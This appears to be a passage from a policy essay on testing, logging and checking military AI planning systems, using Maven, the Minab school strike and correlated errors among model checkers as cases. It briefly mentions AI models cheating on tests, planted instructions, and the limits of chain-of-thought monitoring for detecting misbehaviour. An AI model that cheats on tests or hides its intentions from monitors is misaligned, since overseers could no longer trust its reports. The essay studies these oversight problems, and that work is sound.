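NATO's own version of Maven reached "full technical operational capability" on June 22, 2026. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) describes two separate approvals. In a letter of June 26, NATO's communications agency confirmed that the system met every requirement of Allied Command Operations, the command that uses it. The Security Accreditation Board cleared it for the classified network. Separating these approvals makes sense because a secure system can still give bad advice.

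Most of the public evidence concerns exercises. *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) mentions extensive tests during 2025 and an exercise that ended on May 13, 2026. The German general who ran the exercise centre said that his staff had tested functions that automated the exercise script and the opposing side's responses. Neither account gives an error rate. These tests are useful, but they are weak evidence that the system's recommendations would be reliable in a war.

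NATO's declaration also came after headquarters had begun using the system. Janes (2026) reported in March that one joint command already had Maven and that another would receive it in April or May. Because the platform supports any AI model, approving it cannot show whether a model someone connects later will give sound advice.

Britain puts more weight on making named people responsible. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, makes senior officers responsible for how their parts of the ministry use AI. This would address Kane and Chaudhry's complaint about Memorandum 11, since an officer in the strait would know whom to call, but the person called would still need test results to act on.

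### Why an update can undo a test

A language model uses the same parameters for every task, so training that improves its convoy timetables can also change its recommendations about a neutral coast. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked two versions of GPT-4, released three months apart, whether numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84 to 51 per cent, partly because the later version was less likely to work through the steps when asked. Those models are obsolete, but current ones can also change between versions. In the test by peralice, a one-line note sharply reduced cheating in Claude Fable 5.2 but had little effect on Fable 5.1.

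The model is only one of the parts that can change. A developer may rewrite the hidden instructions, adjust a content filter or compress the model to fit on a ship's computer. The manual also lists new sensors and data feeds. "Version" should therefore mean the whole product, including its instructions, documents and connected programs, and a change to any of them should count as an update.

A supplier could make such a change without telling anyone. Memorandum 11 requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can "materially modify" a system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The contract for the strait system should define that phrase broadly and require the supplier to keep the previous version available. The force can then retest the system whenever a change comes up for approval.

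Better scores on the supplier's benchmarks are not enough to justify fielding a system. CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures may not track performance in operations and advises program offices to keep revising those measures with testers and operators.

### A rule for retesting

A practical retest needs a fixed set of problems, a fresh set and a threshold that blocks the release. For the strait system, which produces one top-ranked schedule per problem, the rule could look like this:

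| Set | Contents | Blocks the release if |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed regression set | The same 1,000 convoy problems for every version | A serious type of fault increases by more than chance would explain |
| Fresh hidden set | 600 new problems that the developer has never seen | Fewer than 570 schedules are viable, or two or more enter the neighbour's waters |

The fixed set shows exactly which answers changed. But developers gradually learn what is in it and may tune the system to pass, so testers use the hidden set to check whether the improvement carries over to new problems. After each release, the testers can move the used hidden problems into the fixed set and write new ones.

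Someone has to write the thresholds down before the test, and the person who wants the release should not be able to change them. Emergencies will sometimes justify an exception. Memorandum 11 offers a useful model from a different context. It lets agencies keep a contract they would otherwise have to end, but each exception lasts no more than a year, and the head of the agency must report it within 30 days. A testing waiver could carry the same conditions, with a much shorter limit.

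### When the average improves and the advice gets worse

Suppose the supplier offers an update and the testers run both versions on the fixed set. These are invented results:

| Main fault in the schedule | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel or timing does not work | 26 | 6 |
| Uses a ship or equipment that is unavailable | 12 | 5 |
| Ignores the weather | 8 | 3 |
| Enters the neighbour's waters | 4 | 16 |
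| **Total faulty, out of 1,000** | **50** | **30** |
| **Valid** | **95%** | **97%** |

The update raises validity from 95 to 97 per cent, but the new version breaks one of the commander's hard limits four times as often. If an ordinary bad schedule counts for 100 points, as in the earlier example, and an incursion for 1,000, the total harm roughly doubles, from 8,600 points to 17,400, even though the new version has two-fifths fewer faults.

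The testers should check whether the increase could be due to chance. Because both versions faced the same problems, the testers can count only those on which the versions differed. Suppose two problems produced an incursion only in the old version and 14 only in the new one. If the versions were equally prone to this fault, a split at least that uneven would occur about four times in 1,000, so the update fails the first condition.

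At a rate of 16 in 1,000, a test of only 100 problems would have about a one-in-five chance of containing no incursions. Over a 30-day operation with one schedule a day, the same rate gives a 38 per cent chance that the system recommends at least one incursion, compared with 11 per cent for the old version.

The new version would almost certainly fail the hidden set as well. To pass, a version can make at most one incursion in 600 problems, which supports a claim that its true rate is below 1 per cent. The old version, which the staff already relies on, would also fail that test about seven times in ten, so rolling back the update would only partly fix the problem. The developer could add a short program that rejects any route across the neighbour's boundary, and the testers would then run both sets again on the whole product.

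### Whether testing slows adoption

Memorandum 11 blames previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the use of AI, and there is a serious argument against delay. If suppliers replace their models every 90 days, a 60-day test leaves only 30 days to use the model before its successor appears. During the test, the force keeps using the old version. If the new version in the example had halved every type of fault, each 1,000 schedules planned during the delay would have included 25 avoidable failures. The manual also sets no date for its missing chapter on generative AI, so a force that waited for that chapter could wait indefinitely.

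On the other side, the Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for testing during development, argues that early tests of how people and software work together avoid costly rework. Kane and Chaudhry argue that an advantage comes from using AI across a whole force, not from fielding it first. They expect AI to stay in a few enthusiastic offices without the staff and facilities to evaluate it. The Pentagon missed the July demonstrations even with a board that could waive testing rules, which fits their argument. But it has not explained the delay, so the cause may be unrelated to evaluation.

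The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum rejects a choice between faster adoption and assured systems and promises both. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reads the same memorandum as a decisive shift from cautious governance to speed. The memorandum does include both aims, but it has no rule for what to do when a model is 29 days old and has not passed testing.

How long testing delays a system depends largely on when the work happens. In the strait, a program could check the routes and fuel in all 1,600 schedules within minutes. If three officers each graded the 600 hidden schedules at five minutes apiece, grading would take 150 hours, or three days for ten officers who grade for five hours a day. That is well within a 30-day rule. Writing the problems takes far longer, but testers can do it before the model exists, using requests from exercises and daily work.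 This preparation delays the first system but speeds up every later update. It also needs permanent staff, so cutting the testing office may make testing look slower than it has to be.

### What to log and when to stop

Tests before release cannot cover everything that happens in a campaign. The manual requires testers to document unexpected outcomes and to support monitoring of fielded systems, including prompt detection of data drift, a gradual change in the information a system receives. In the strait, a useful log entry would hold:

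- the officer's exact request, the time, and the version of every part of the product
- the reports that the system used and when each was written
- the full ranked list, with any stated confidence, because a good option in fourth place is worth knowing about
- what the officer accepted, changed or rejected, how long the check took, and why
- what happened afterwards, including near misses

Near misses easily go unrecorded. When an officer deletes a convoy route that the system has drawn through a neighbouring country's waters, nothing goes wrong and nobody has a reason to write a report, even though the mistake is the clearest warning about the system that the staff will get.

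Some changes in the log should trigger action without a meeting. Suppose officers review 140 recommendations a week and normally reject 10 per cent, or 14. If the true rejection rate has not changed, they would reject 25 or more in only about three weeks out of 1,000, so a count that high should trigger a retest. A sudden fall in rejections also needs checking, because the system may have improved or the officers may have stopped reading the recommendations. To find out which, someone can regrade a random sample of accepted recommendations each week.

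| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| Rejections rise above the agreed limit | Check every recommendation more closely and run the fixed set again |
| A recommendation breaks a hard limit | Suspend that type of recommendation until the developer finds the cause |
| A new ship, sensor or enemy tactic lies outside the tests | Restrict the system to tasks the tests still cover |
| The product changed without approval | Return to the last approved version |
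| Someone has altered the data or planted instructions | Disconnect the system and review recent recommendations |
| The same serious fault returns after a fix | Withdraw the system from that task |

Any watch officer should be able to suspend a function at once, since a mistaken suspension only slows the strait staff's planning for some hours. Restoring the function should require test results and the approval of someone more senior, because a mistake there could lead to the loss of a ship.

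The manual calls for the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode if the system performs poorly. An earlier version doesn't help if it has the same fault or if the enemy has learned to exploit it. The staff then has to plan convoys by hand, which takes practice. If the officers in the strait write one schedule a week without the system, they keep the skill and get a human plan to compare with the machine's.

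## Checking that the information behind a recommendation is current

An approved version of a well-tested system can still make a disastrous recommendation if one of the records it uses is false. Suppose a record lists a building on the strait's northern shore as a missile store, but the enemy's health ministry turned it into a clinic five years ago. The system correctly works out that the building is in range, that a missile store there would supply the batteries firing at convoys, and that one bomb would destroy the building. An officer who checks only the reasoning will find nothing wrong, because each step follows from the record.

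A staff that strikes ten targets a day could bomb the clinic too, but it can find out what happened and look for similar errors before it strikes a hundred more. At a thousand targets a day, those similar errors happen before anyone has studied the first.

### The pace of the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began their campaign on February 28, 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, and 13,000 after one month. That is one target every 86 seconds on the first day and a little over 400 a day afterwards. By July the head of US Central Command, which ran the American side of the war, had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but the war continued.

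The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that, according to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. The system then identified the unit best placed to strike each target and generated courses of action, including the munitions to use.

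Accounts of what Claude did inside Maven differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents. The difference affects what a checker should look for, because a model that summarises a file may leave out its date, while a model that proposes targets influences which files anyone opens.

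The time for checking was also longer than the rate of strikes suggests. Albergotti's sources say that Central Command keeps a list of fixed sites that it has compiled over decades, and that military lawyers scrutinise it. Human reviewers would have checked the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Nobody has published how long they spent on each target. But the attackers chose the day the war began, so their staffs could have checked most of the fixed sites weeks earlier.

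### The school in Minab

On the first day a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard uses other buildings on the same block, and Just Security calls those buildings a lawful target. Satellite images from 2013 show roads connecting the school building to the rest of the naval base, according to the US news site TribLive. By September 2016 a partition separated them, and a sports field appeared over time. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the school had its own entrance by then.

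The US target database kept the old classification. The Decoder, summarising Bloomberg reporting carried by the Los Angeles Times, says an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years late.

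*27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, a commentary by dolos, suggests how such an entry could survive. Planners probably gave the whole compound one database number, put an aim point on each building and added the compound to a plan for a possible war, which was then set aside. This is informed guesswork, but the same fault occurred in 1999, when US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after target databases had failed to record that the embassy had moved.

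Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, reports that senior commanders bypassed warnings that information about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Three sources told CNN that staff had received the warnings, and two said commanders bypassed them for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. According to The New Arab's summary of the same reporting, the warnings were in the software used to develop targets and called for staff to verify old information again.

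Counts of the dead vary. O'Connor gives 156 civilians, including 120 children. In March, Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 deaths. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) cited Iranian state media for at least 175, and Cohen cites a later state media count of 182 (168 children and 14 adults). Human Rights Watch researchers partly checked lists of the dead by matching some names with details on body bags and caskets (*Iran*, 2026).

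The official inquiry has produced little in public:

- **March:** Bowman and colleagues reported that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. According to Human Rights Watch, it also found that Central Command officers had set the strike's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced an investigation under a general from outside Central Command, as Reuters (2026) reported.
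- **April:** The general submitted a report to Central Command, which kept it. A US official told CNN that the failures went back years and needed further study.
- **May:** The head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).
- **July:** Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported growing pressure from Congress. AP (2026) found that the administration had still not directly accepted blame.
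- **November:** O'Connor wrote on the 26th that the Pentagon had yet to release its findings.

Satellite images show that the building was separate from the base years before the strike. Other evidence strongly suggests that the weapon was American, including a video, verified by The New York Times (2026), of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base next door. The reports of the unread note, the bypassed warnings and the motive for bypassing them come from unnamed sources. Their accounts are consistent with each other, but some of the sources may work for offices that want others to be blamed.

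### Whether AI contributed

Officials told The New York Times in March that the strike probably reflected a common human error in wartime, and Albergotti's sources agreed. Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than a human staff. Reuters had found the school simply by scanning Iranian business listings.

The officials are probably right about where the error began, since the building's use changed years before Claude existed. The claim that AI would have caught the error is weaker, because Maven was in use that day, with Claude as part of it, and the strike still went ahead. Albergotti also wrote in March, before CNN reported that commanders had bypassed warnings. If that report is right, the staff already had enough information to know they should check again.

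Critics respond that fast workflows carry old errors forward. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian deaths "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which only copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment said in O'Connor's article that operators have very little time to review each target. Lawfare likewise criticizes the Defense Department's practice, not the presence of AI.

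These positions are compatible, since an analyst may have failed to correct a record and a rushed process may then have led to a strike based on it. O'Connor lists over-reliance on AI among the reported causes, but nobody has published the evidence needed to test this, including whether Maven proposed the building or only matched a missile to it, what warning appeared on the screen, and how long anyone spent checking. A log of each recommendation and its check would provide all of this evidence.

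### How many bad records get through

Nobody has published how many target records are so out of date that a strike based on them would hit civilians. If the rate were 1 in 500, a list of 1,000 targets would contain about two such records, and a check that caught 80 per cent of them would miss an average of 0.4 per list.

| Targets struck | Dangerous records on the list | Left after the check | Chance that at least one gets through |
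|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.4 | 33% |
| 13,000 | 26 | 5.2 | 99% |

A check that is good enough for 100 targets is therefore poor protection for 13,000. On a list of 1,000, the check would have to catch more than 97 per cent of dangerous records to keep the chance of even one strike based on such a record below 5 per cent.

Adding a second check that also catches 80 per cent would leave 0.08, but only if it misses different records. Staff at Minab reportedly reviewed the building repeatedly, and the reviews changed nothing. Ten reviews would catch few more errors than one if every reviewer consulted the same database.

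A faster campaign also strikes more targets before the force can learn from its first mistake. Cohen reports that analysts completed the first two stages of the damage assessment at Minab within a week. At the campaign's average pace, the attackers would have struck about 3,500 targets in that time. If 1 record in 500 were dangerous and nobody checked them, seven of those strikes would have hit civilians. At 50 targets a day, the number would be 0.7.

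Even a quick assessment helps only if it reaches the people who choose the next targets. Cohen's sources say Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews, while strikes on Iran continued. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage of the assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. A US official said the independent inquiry was meant to replace it.

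### A date, a source and an expiry rule

Each fact in a target record needs a source and the date someone last observed it, rather than the date someone last opened the file. At Minab, a "last reviewed" field might have shown a recent date beside a classification that had been wrong since 2016.

A recommendation is only as current as its oldest essential fact. A strike plan may use weather from an hour ago, aircraft positions from a minute ago and a building's description from ten years ago. If a language model summarizes all this in one paragraph, the whole paragraph will look up to date. The system should therefore show the oldest essential fact, with its date and source, at the top of each recommendation.

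A confidence score cannot replace a check that the information is current. Military Times describes an experimental US Air Force targeting system that was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions in 2021, while reporting 90 per cent confidence. Even a well-calibrated image recogniser could be 99 per cent sure, correctly, that an old photograph shows a naval building, although the navy may no longer use it.

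Expiry rules turn dates into action. If a type of fact changes at an average rate h, and the commander accepts a probability ε that it is out of date, the record should expire after:

t = −ln(1 − ε) / h

The rates and tolerances in this table are assumptions:

| Fact | Rate of change | Accepted chance that it is out of date | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a building near homes | 1% a year | 1 in 500 | 73 days |
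| Use of a radar station on an empty hill | 1% a year | 1 in 50 | 2 years |
| Position of a launcher on a truck | Moves every 6 hours on average | 1 in 10 | 38 minutes |

The first two facts change equally often, but the information about the building expires ten times sooner because an error there could kill a roomful of people. An error about the launcher would usually waste a missile on an empty field, so the commander can accept more errors of that kind. If the launcher is parked in a town, the commander has to accept fewer.

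A force can estimate rates of change by rechecking a random sample of old records and counting how many are wrong. The rates will vary from place to place. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more targets than earlier reported* mentions a clinic that was walled off between 2022 and 2023, years after the school was. A record that an analyst confirmed in 2021 could, by 2023, still have been right about the school but wrong about the clinic.

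Some facts, such as whether a building is empty, depend on the local calendar and the hour. The missile hit Minab on a Saturday, which was a school day. The staff has to check such facts against the planned time of the strike, and again if that time changes.

### Fresh images and contradicting notes

When a record expires, the next step is to look at the site. In the process Albergotti describes, human reviewers can request a computer comparison of satellite images if they notice something odd. But reviewers with an outdated description have little reason to notice anything odd, so the software should compare images of every target on the list, even when no reviewer asks.

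The earlier image in a comparison should date from when someone first classified the building as military, which for the Minab building means 2013 or earlier. According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that the imagery behind the Minab strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The partition wall was already there by then, so comparing that image with one from 2026 might have shown no important change.

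Checking a recommendation against recent images is not always reliable. Military Times reports that Maven's accuracy at identifying objects fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather, and an enemy who expects this check may stage what the images show. People can also misread a current image. In August 2021 a US strike in Afghanistan killed ten civilians after operators had followed the wrong man's car by drone for hours.

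A search for contradicting notes could have found the 2019 warning without a new image. The search has to cover every intelligence system, and it should use coordinates as well as names, because a search for "naval facility" may not return a note about a school. Language models are well suited to reading the results, but getting access to every system is difficult. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the target database.

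Some targeting experts want the information behind a recommendation to be compared automatically with public services such as Google Maps. This is a good idea, but looking up 1,000 sites online the night before an attack could reveal a military staff's plans. The staff should instead download the map of the whole country and search its own copy.

Forces also keep no-strike lists of hospitals, schools and other protected sites. Checking a target against the list will not flag a school that nobody has added. A former official quoted by TribLive said that the US list was well known to be out of date, and that work on it stopped when the Pentagon cut the office responsible. Central Command denied reports that it had only one person on the mission but gave no details. A site's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that it is military, so the system should show the date of the list's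 last update for that area.

### Blocking a recommendation when someone skips a check

If CNN's sources are right, the software at Minab warned its users, but commanders went ahead. A warning that appears on hundreds of old records at once is easy to dismiss. A stricter design would keep a target with expired information off the ranked list until an analyst attaches a newer observation, such as a dated image, rather than just clicking "reviewed".

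The Decoder describes "target vetting", which checks the intelligence behind a target, as an optional step in US practice. A former senior intelligence official said omitting it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone ordered it before the Iran strikes. The law of war, however, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, as Human Rights Watch explains. It is hard to argue that a 20-minute check is unfeasible for a target that has stood in the same place for decades.

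The only published timing for any of these checks is the 24 to 48 hours that Albergotti gives for the final review. The following estimates are assumptions for a list of 1,000 targets and ten analysts:

| Check | Work involved | Time for the whole list |
|---|---|---|
| Dates, sources and expiry | Software reads each record | Minutes |
| Comparison of images already held | Software flags about 100 sites; an analyst spends 20 minutes on each | 3.3 hours |
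| Search for contradicting notes | Software finds conflicts at 50 sites; an analyst spends 15 minutes on each | 1.3 hours |
| New image of a site | A satellite or drone has to pass in clear weather | Hours to days |
| Override of a block | A senior officer reads the file and gives a reason | 10 minutes per target |

Everything except the new images would take less than five hours, which fits easily into the final review. The times in the table depend on having ten competent analysts and connected databases, which the Pentagon has spent years working on so far. Jack Shanahan, the general who first led the Pentagon's Maven project, told the Los Angeles Times that he could already barely find people for targeting jobs in 2017.

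A block will sometimes remove good targets. The New Arab reports that analysts could not update all the information before the war began. Suppose 300 records on the strait's list have expired and the staff can verify only 200 of them before the first night. Commanders may object that they can surprise the enemy only once and that the missiles in the other 100 buildings will be gone by morning, and they will be right about some of those buildings. The block should allow a named officer to override it for one target at a time, after seeing the date of the last observation and a current map of what stands nearby. A general override for the whole list would bring back the rush that CNN's sources described. If a shore battery is already firing at a convoy, its missile launches are fresh evidence that it is military, so the officer needs to check only who is near it now.

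## Checking each recommendation with software and second opinions

A plan built on fresh, accurate records can still send a convoy into an uncleared minefield. Software can find many such faults before an officer reads the plan. The fastest checks take seconds, so a staff should run them first and keep the slow ones for plans that pass.

Suppose that on the evening of day 8 the strait system proposes this plan for the next day:

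- 05:00: aircraft destroy a missile battery on the northern shore with infrared-guided missiles. The plan states that no air defences protect the battery.
- 05:15: a minehunter starts to clear the shipping lane.
- 06:00: the first convoy enters the lane with two destroyers.
- 18:00: the second convoy follows with the other two.

The plan reads well, but several parts of it would go wrong.

### Rule checks

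A rule check is an ordinary program that compares each line of a plan with a table or a limit. It can check that the target is within range, the fuel will last, the weapon works in the forecast weather, the aim point is far enough from every site on the no-strike list, and no route crosses the neighbour's waters. It gives the same answer every time and can report which rule a plan breaks. The forecast for 05:00 is low cloud, so the infrared missiles would fail, as in the DASH-2 example. The program blocks the strike, and the system substitutes satellite-guided bombs.

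Only some rules of engagement, the orders on when a force may fire, are easy to write as code. A program can check a ban on entering the neighbour's waters against a line on a chart. But an order to fire only on boats that show hostile intent requires judgement, and a program can confirm only that the plan cites some evidence of intent. The program should send such items to an officer instead of marking them as passed.

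The tables can also be wrong. According to Breaking Defense, DASH-3 used unclassified approximations of real performance data because certifying new software for classified networks might have taken months. A range check built on approximate figures could approve a shot at a target that is out of range. A missing rule produces no warning, so the screen should list every rule the software checked, not just the ones the plan broke.

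A checking program also needs the plan in fixed fields, such as ship, place, time and weapon, but a language model normally writes prose. If the model makes a mistake when converting its prose into those fields, the program can approve a plan that differs from the one the captains receive. It is safer to check the fields and then have a program generate the orders from them.

### Solvers and simulators that return the fault

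Each line of the corrected plan is possible on its own, but together they conflict. Clearing the lane takes four hours, so the lane won't be safe before 09:15, but the first convoy enters at 06:00. To find this conflict, a program has to either step through the plan in order (a simulator) or search for a schedule that meets all the constraints at once (a solver).

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposed a general design for this. The language model suggests a plan, and separate programs called critics test it for errors of cause and effect, timing and resources. A controller collects the faults and sends them back to the model, which tries again until all these critics accept the plan or the attempts run out. In the strait, a fault might read, "First convoy enters at 06:00; lane clear at 09:15." The model moves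 the convoy to 09:30, and the critics test the whole plan again in case the change has caused a new conflict.

The language model never certifies its own plan. In an earlier experiment by the same group, GPT-4 did worse on a puzzle similar to map colouring when it criticised its own solutions, because it rejected correct ones and moved on to wrong ones.

Models did much better with an outside checker. On Blocks World, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a required order, GPT-4 alone solved about 35 per cent of problems. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from the checker, it solved 82 per cent, and it solved 70 per cent on a puzzle about delivering packages. When the researchers disguised the block puzzle by renaming its objects and actions, the rate with feedback was only about 10 per cent, because the model rarely proposed anything close to a solution and a checker that rejects bad plans cannot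 supply good ones itself.

The claim in the paper's title now looks much weaker. Later in 2024, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8 per cent of the block puzzles without help, and 52.8 per cent of the disguised ones. There is still good reason to use an outside checker, since even the best tool in DASH-3 produced three invalid plans in every hundred.

Kambhampati and colleagues promise only that a plan is correct according to the checker's model of the world. If that model allows four hours for clearing the lane and the job takes six in a strong current, a plan that passes the check will still send the convoy into mines. They suggest that language models could help experts write the checker's model, which would save work. But staff should compare the resulting model with the ships' logs, because a language model that underestimates clearing times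 could put the same error into both the plan and the check.

A plan that passes the checker on the fourteenth attempt deserves a closer look than one that passes on the first, because repeated failures suggest that the model rarely produces good plans for that problem. Suppose the checker passes every good plan and, by mistake, one bad plan in ten. If 70 per cent of the model's proposals are good, a plan that passes has a 96 per cent chance of being good. If only 5 per cent are good, the chance falls to 34 per cent, because the checker then passes more bad plans than good ones.

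### Statements tied to their sources

Rules and simulators do not check the plan's statements about the enemy. To check the claim that no air defences protect the battery, someone has to see where it came from. Dantas and colleagues designed their Brazilian assistant to make sources traceable. It splits manuals into short passages, retrieves the 20 closest to the question, reranks them more carefully and gives the language model at most five. Each passage is labelled with its document title and page number, so an analyst can look it up.

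Their pilot also suggests how much time auditable answers take. The assistant took seven minutes when it gave only the letter of each answer. When it had to justify each answer in two to four lines, which the researchers consider essential for auditing, it took 20 minutes and scored no better. The longer time is close to the human analysts' average of 26.5 minutes, and three of the four analysts got every question right.

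A program can easily confirm that a quotation appears in the cited document, but checking that the quotation supports the claim is harder, and the Brazilian team has not yet built an automatic test for that. In the strait, the plan quotes a drone report as saying "no air defences seen", and a search finds those words in the report. But according to the next sentence, cloud hid the eastern half of the site. The screen should show the surrounding passage so that an officer can see the problem and ask for another look at the site before the aircraft take off.

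### A second opinion from the raw reports

The staff needs a second plan from people or software that have not seen the first, because links to sources cannot show what a plan leaves out. In the strait, a separate cell of three officers receives the commander's intent and the raw reports, and schedules the second convoy for 21:00 instead of 18:00. When the staff asks why, the cell points to a notice from the neighbour's port that the fishing fleet crosses the lane at 18:00. The system's summary of the day's reports had left out the notice, so the cell would probably have chosen 18:00 too if it had worked from that summary.

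A second language model could check a recommendation in minutes, but its value depends on whether the two models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company tended to make similar mistakes, and so did the more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A buyer who pairs two leading models will see fewer errors, but should expect a larger share of them to be the same in both models.

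The same overlap biases a model's evaluation of another model's work. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated weaker models because it accepted any wrong answer it would have given itself. It underrated stronger models because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. If a headquarters uses last year's approved model to check this year's planner, the older model may reject some of the new planner's best advice.

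### Why the checks do not simply multiply

If three checks each catch 60 per cent of faults and their misses are independent, together they miss 6.4 per cent (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), or about two of 30 bad plans. If they all miss the same faults, the second and third checks add nothing, and the three together miss 40 per cent, or 12 of the 30 plans.

For two checks with miss rates m₁ and m₂, the share of faults that both miss is:

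m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between their misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used this formula in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* to study pairs of models that judge the same claims. They read each model's verdict from its internal activity and found an average correlation of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. The table applies those values to two checks that each miss 40 per cent of faults.

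| Correlation between misses | Faults that both checks miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 16% |
| 0.26 (different families) | 22% |
| 0.36 (same family) | 25% |
| 1 (always the same faults) | 40% |

Switching to a checker from a different model family helps by less than three percentage points. In the experiment, it reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent by one method of reading the verdicts, but raised it from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent by another. Accuracy mattered more, so a staff should choose a more accurate checker over one that just comes from a different company. Agreement between models was also weak evidence that a claim was true, since up to 37 per cent of the claims that both accepted were false when the models answered in text. The models judged fixed claims that neither had written, so a model that checks another's plan might share even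 more of its errors.

Adding more models does not solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, and the correction for repeated plans on the same problem works for judges too:

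9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The nine judges therefore provided about as much information as two independent ones. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for its best member. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong on one item in 11. People also disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the "errors" are matters of opinion. Models might do better on questions of fuel or distance.

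With three or more checks, the correlation between pairs is not enough to predict how often they will all miss the same fault. Three checks could each miss half of all faults, and each pair could share a quarter, while all three share either none or a quarter. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on 5.2 per cent of them, more than twice the 2.3 per cent predicted from the pairwise correlations. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, but no vote among those models could have scored above 94.8 per cent on the set. On a set of science questions, the rate of shared failure was 12.7 per cent when models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list. This figure is more worrying for planners, who also have to produce their own answers.

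Checks are less likely to miss the same faults when they use different information, such as a fuel calculation, a new photograph and a phone call to a harbour pilot. To measure how often the checks all miss the same fault, testers can plant known faults in a few hundred old plans, run every check on each plan and count the faults that no check finds.

Gorbett and colleagues also offer a test that takes little effort and needs no answer key. The staff asks each model, in separate conversations, whether the lane will be clear by 09:30 and whether it will still be unsafe then. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. In the experiments with text answers, such contradictions exposed between 30 and 78 per cent of the false claims that both models accepted. The remaining errors were consistent, so they looked the same as correct answers.

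Extra checks also reject good plans. If three independent checks each pass 95 per cent of good plans, only about 86 per cent will pass all three.

### When the system should withhold a recommendation

After these repairs, one doubt remains about the plan for day 9. A patrol crew has reported ordinary mines in the lane, but an intercepted message mentions a new type that the minehunters' sonar cannot detect. The system cannot determine which is right by computing more, so it should withhold the route, explain the conflict and name the quickest way to resolve it, such as a three-hour survey by an uncrewed boat.

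Withholding the system's least confident recommendations helps only if those plans are more likely to be bad. Suppose that 30 of its 100 plans are bad and it withholds the 20 with the lowest confidence scores. If 15 of those are bad, the share of good plans among the other 80 rises from 70 to 81 per cent. If the scores are uninformative, only about six of the 20 are bad, so the share stays at 70 per cent and the staff still has 20 more plans to write by hand.

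Kohli describes Trust-or-Escalate, which uses one model's confidence to decide when a human should review a case and comes with mathematical guarantees. Such guarantees generally assume that new cases resemble the ones used to set the confidence threshold, and an enemy can break that assumption. Disagreement between two models is another useful trigger for review, but the evidence on shared errors is a good reason not to skip review when they agree.

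### Reading the model's reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can reveal a bad assumption that the final plan doesn't state. In the strait case, a line such as "assume the lane takes 45 minutes to clear" would have exposed the timing fault. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warns that the method misses some misbehaviour and that future model development could make it less effective.

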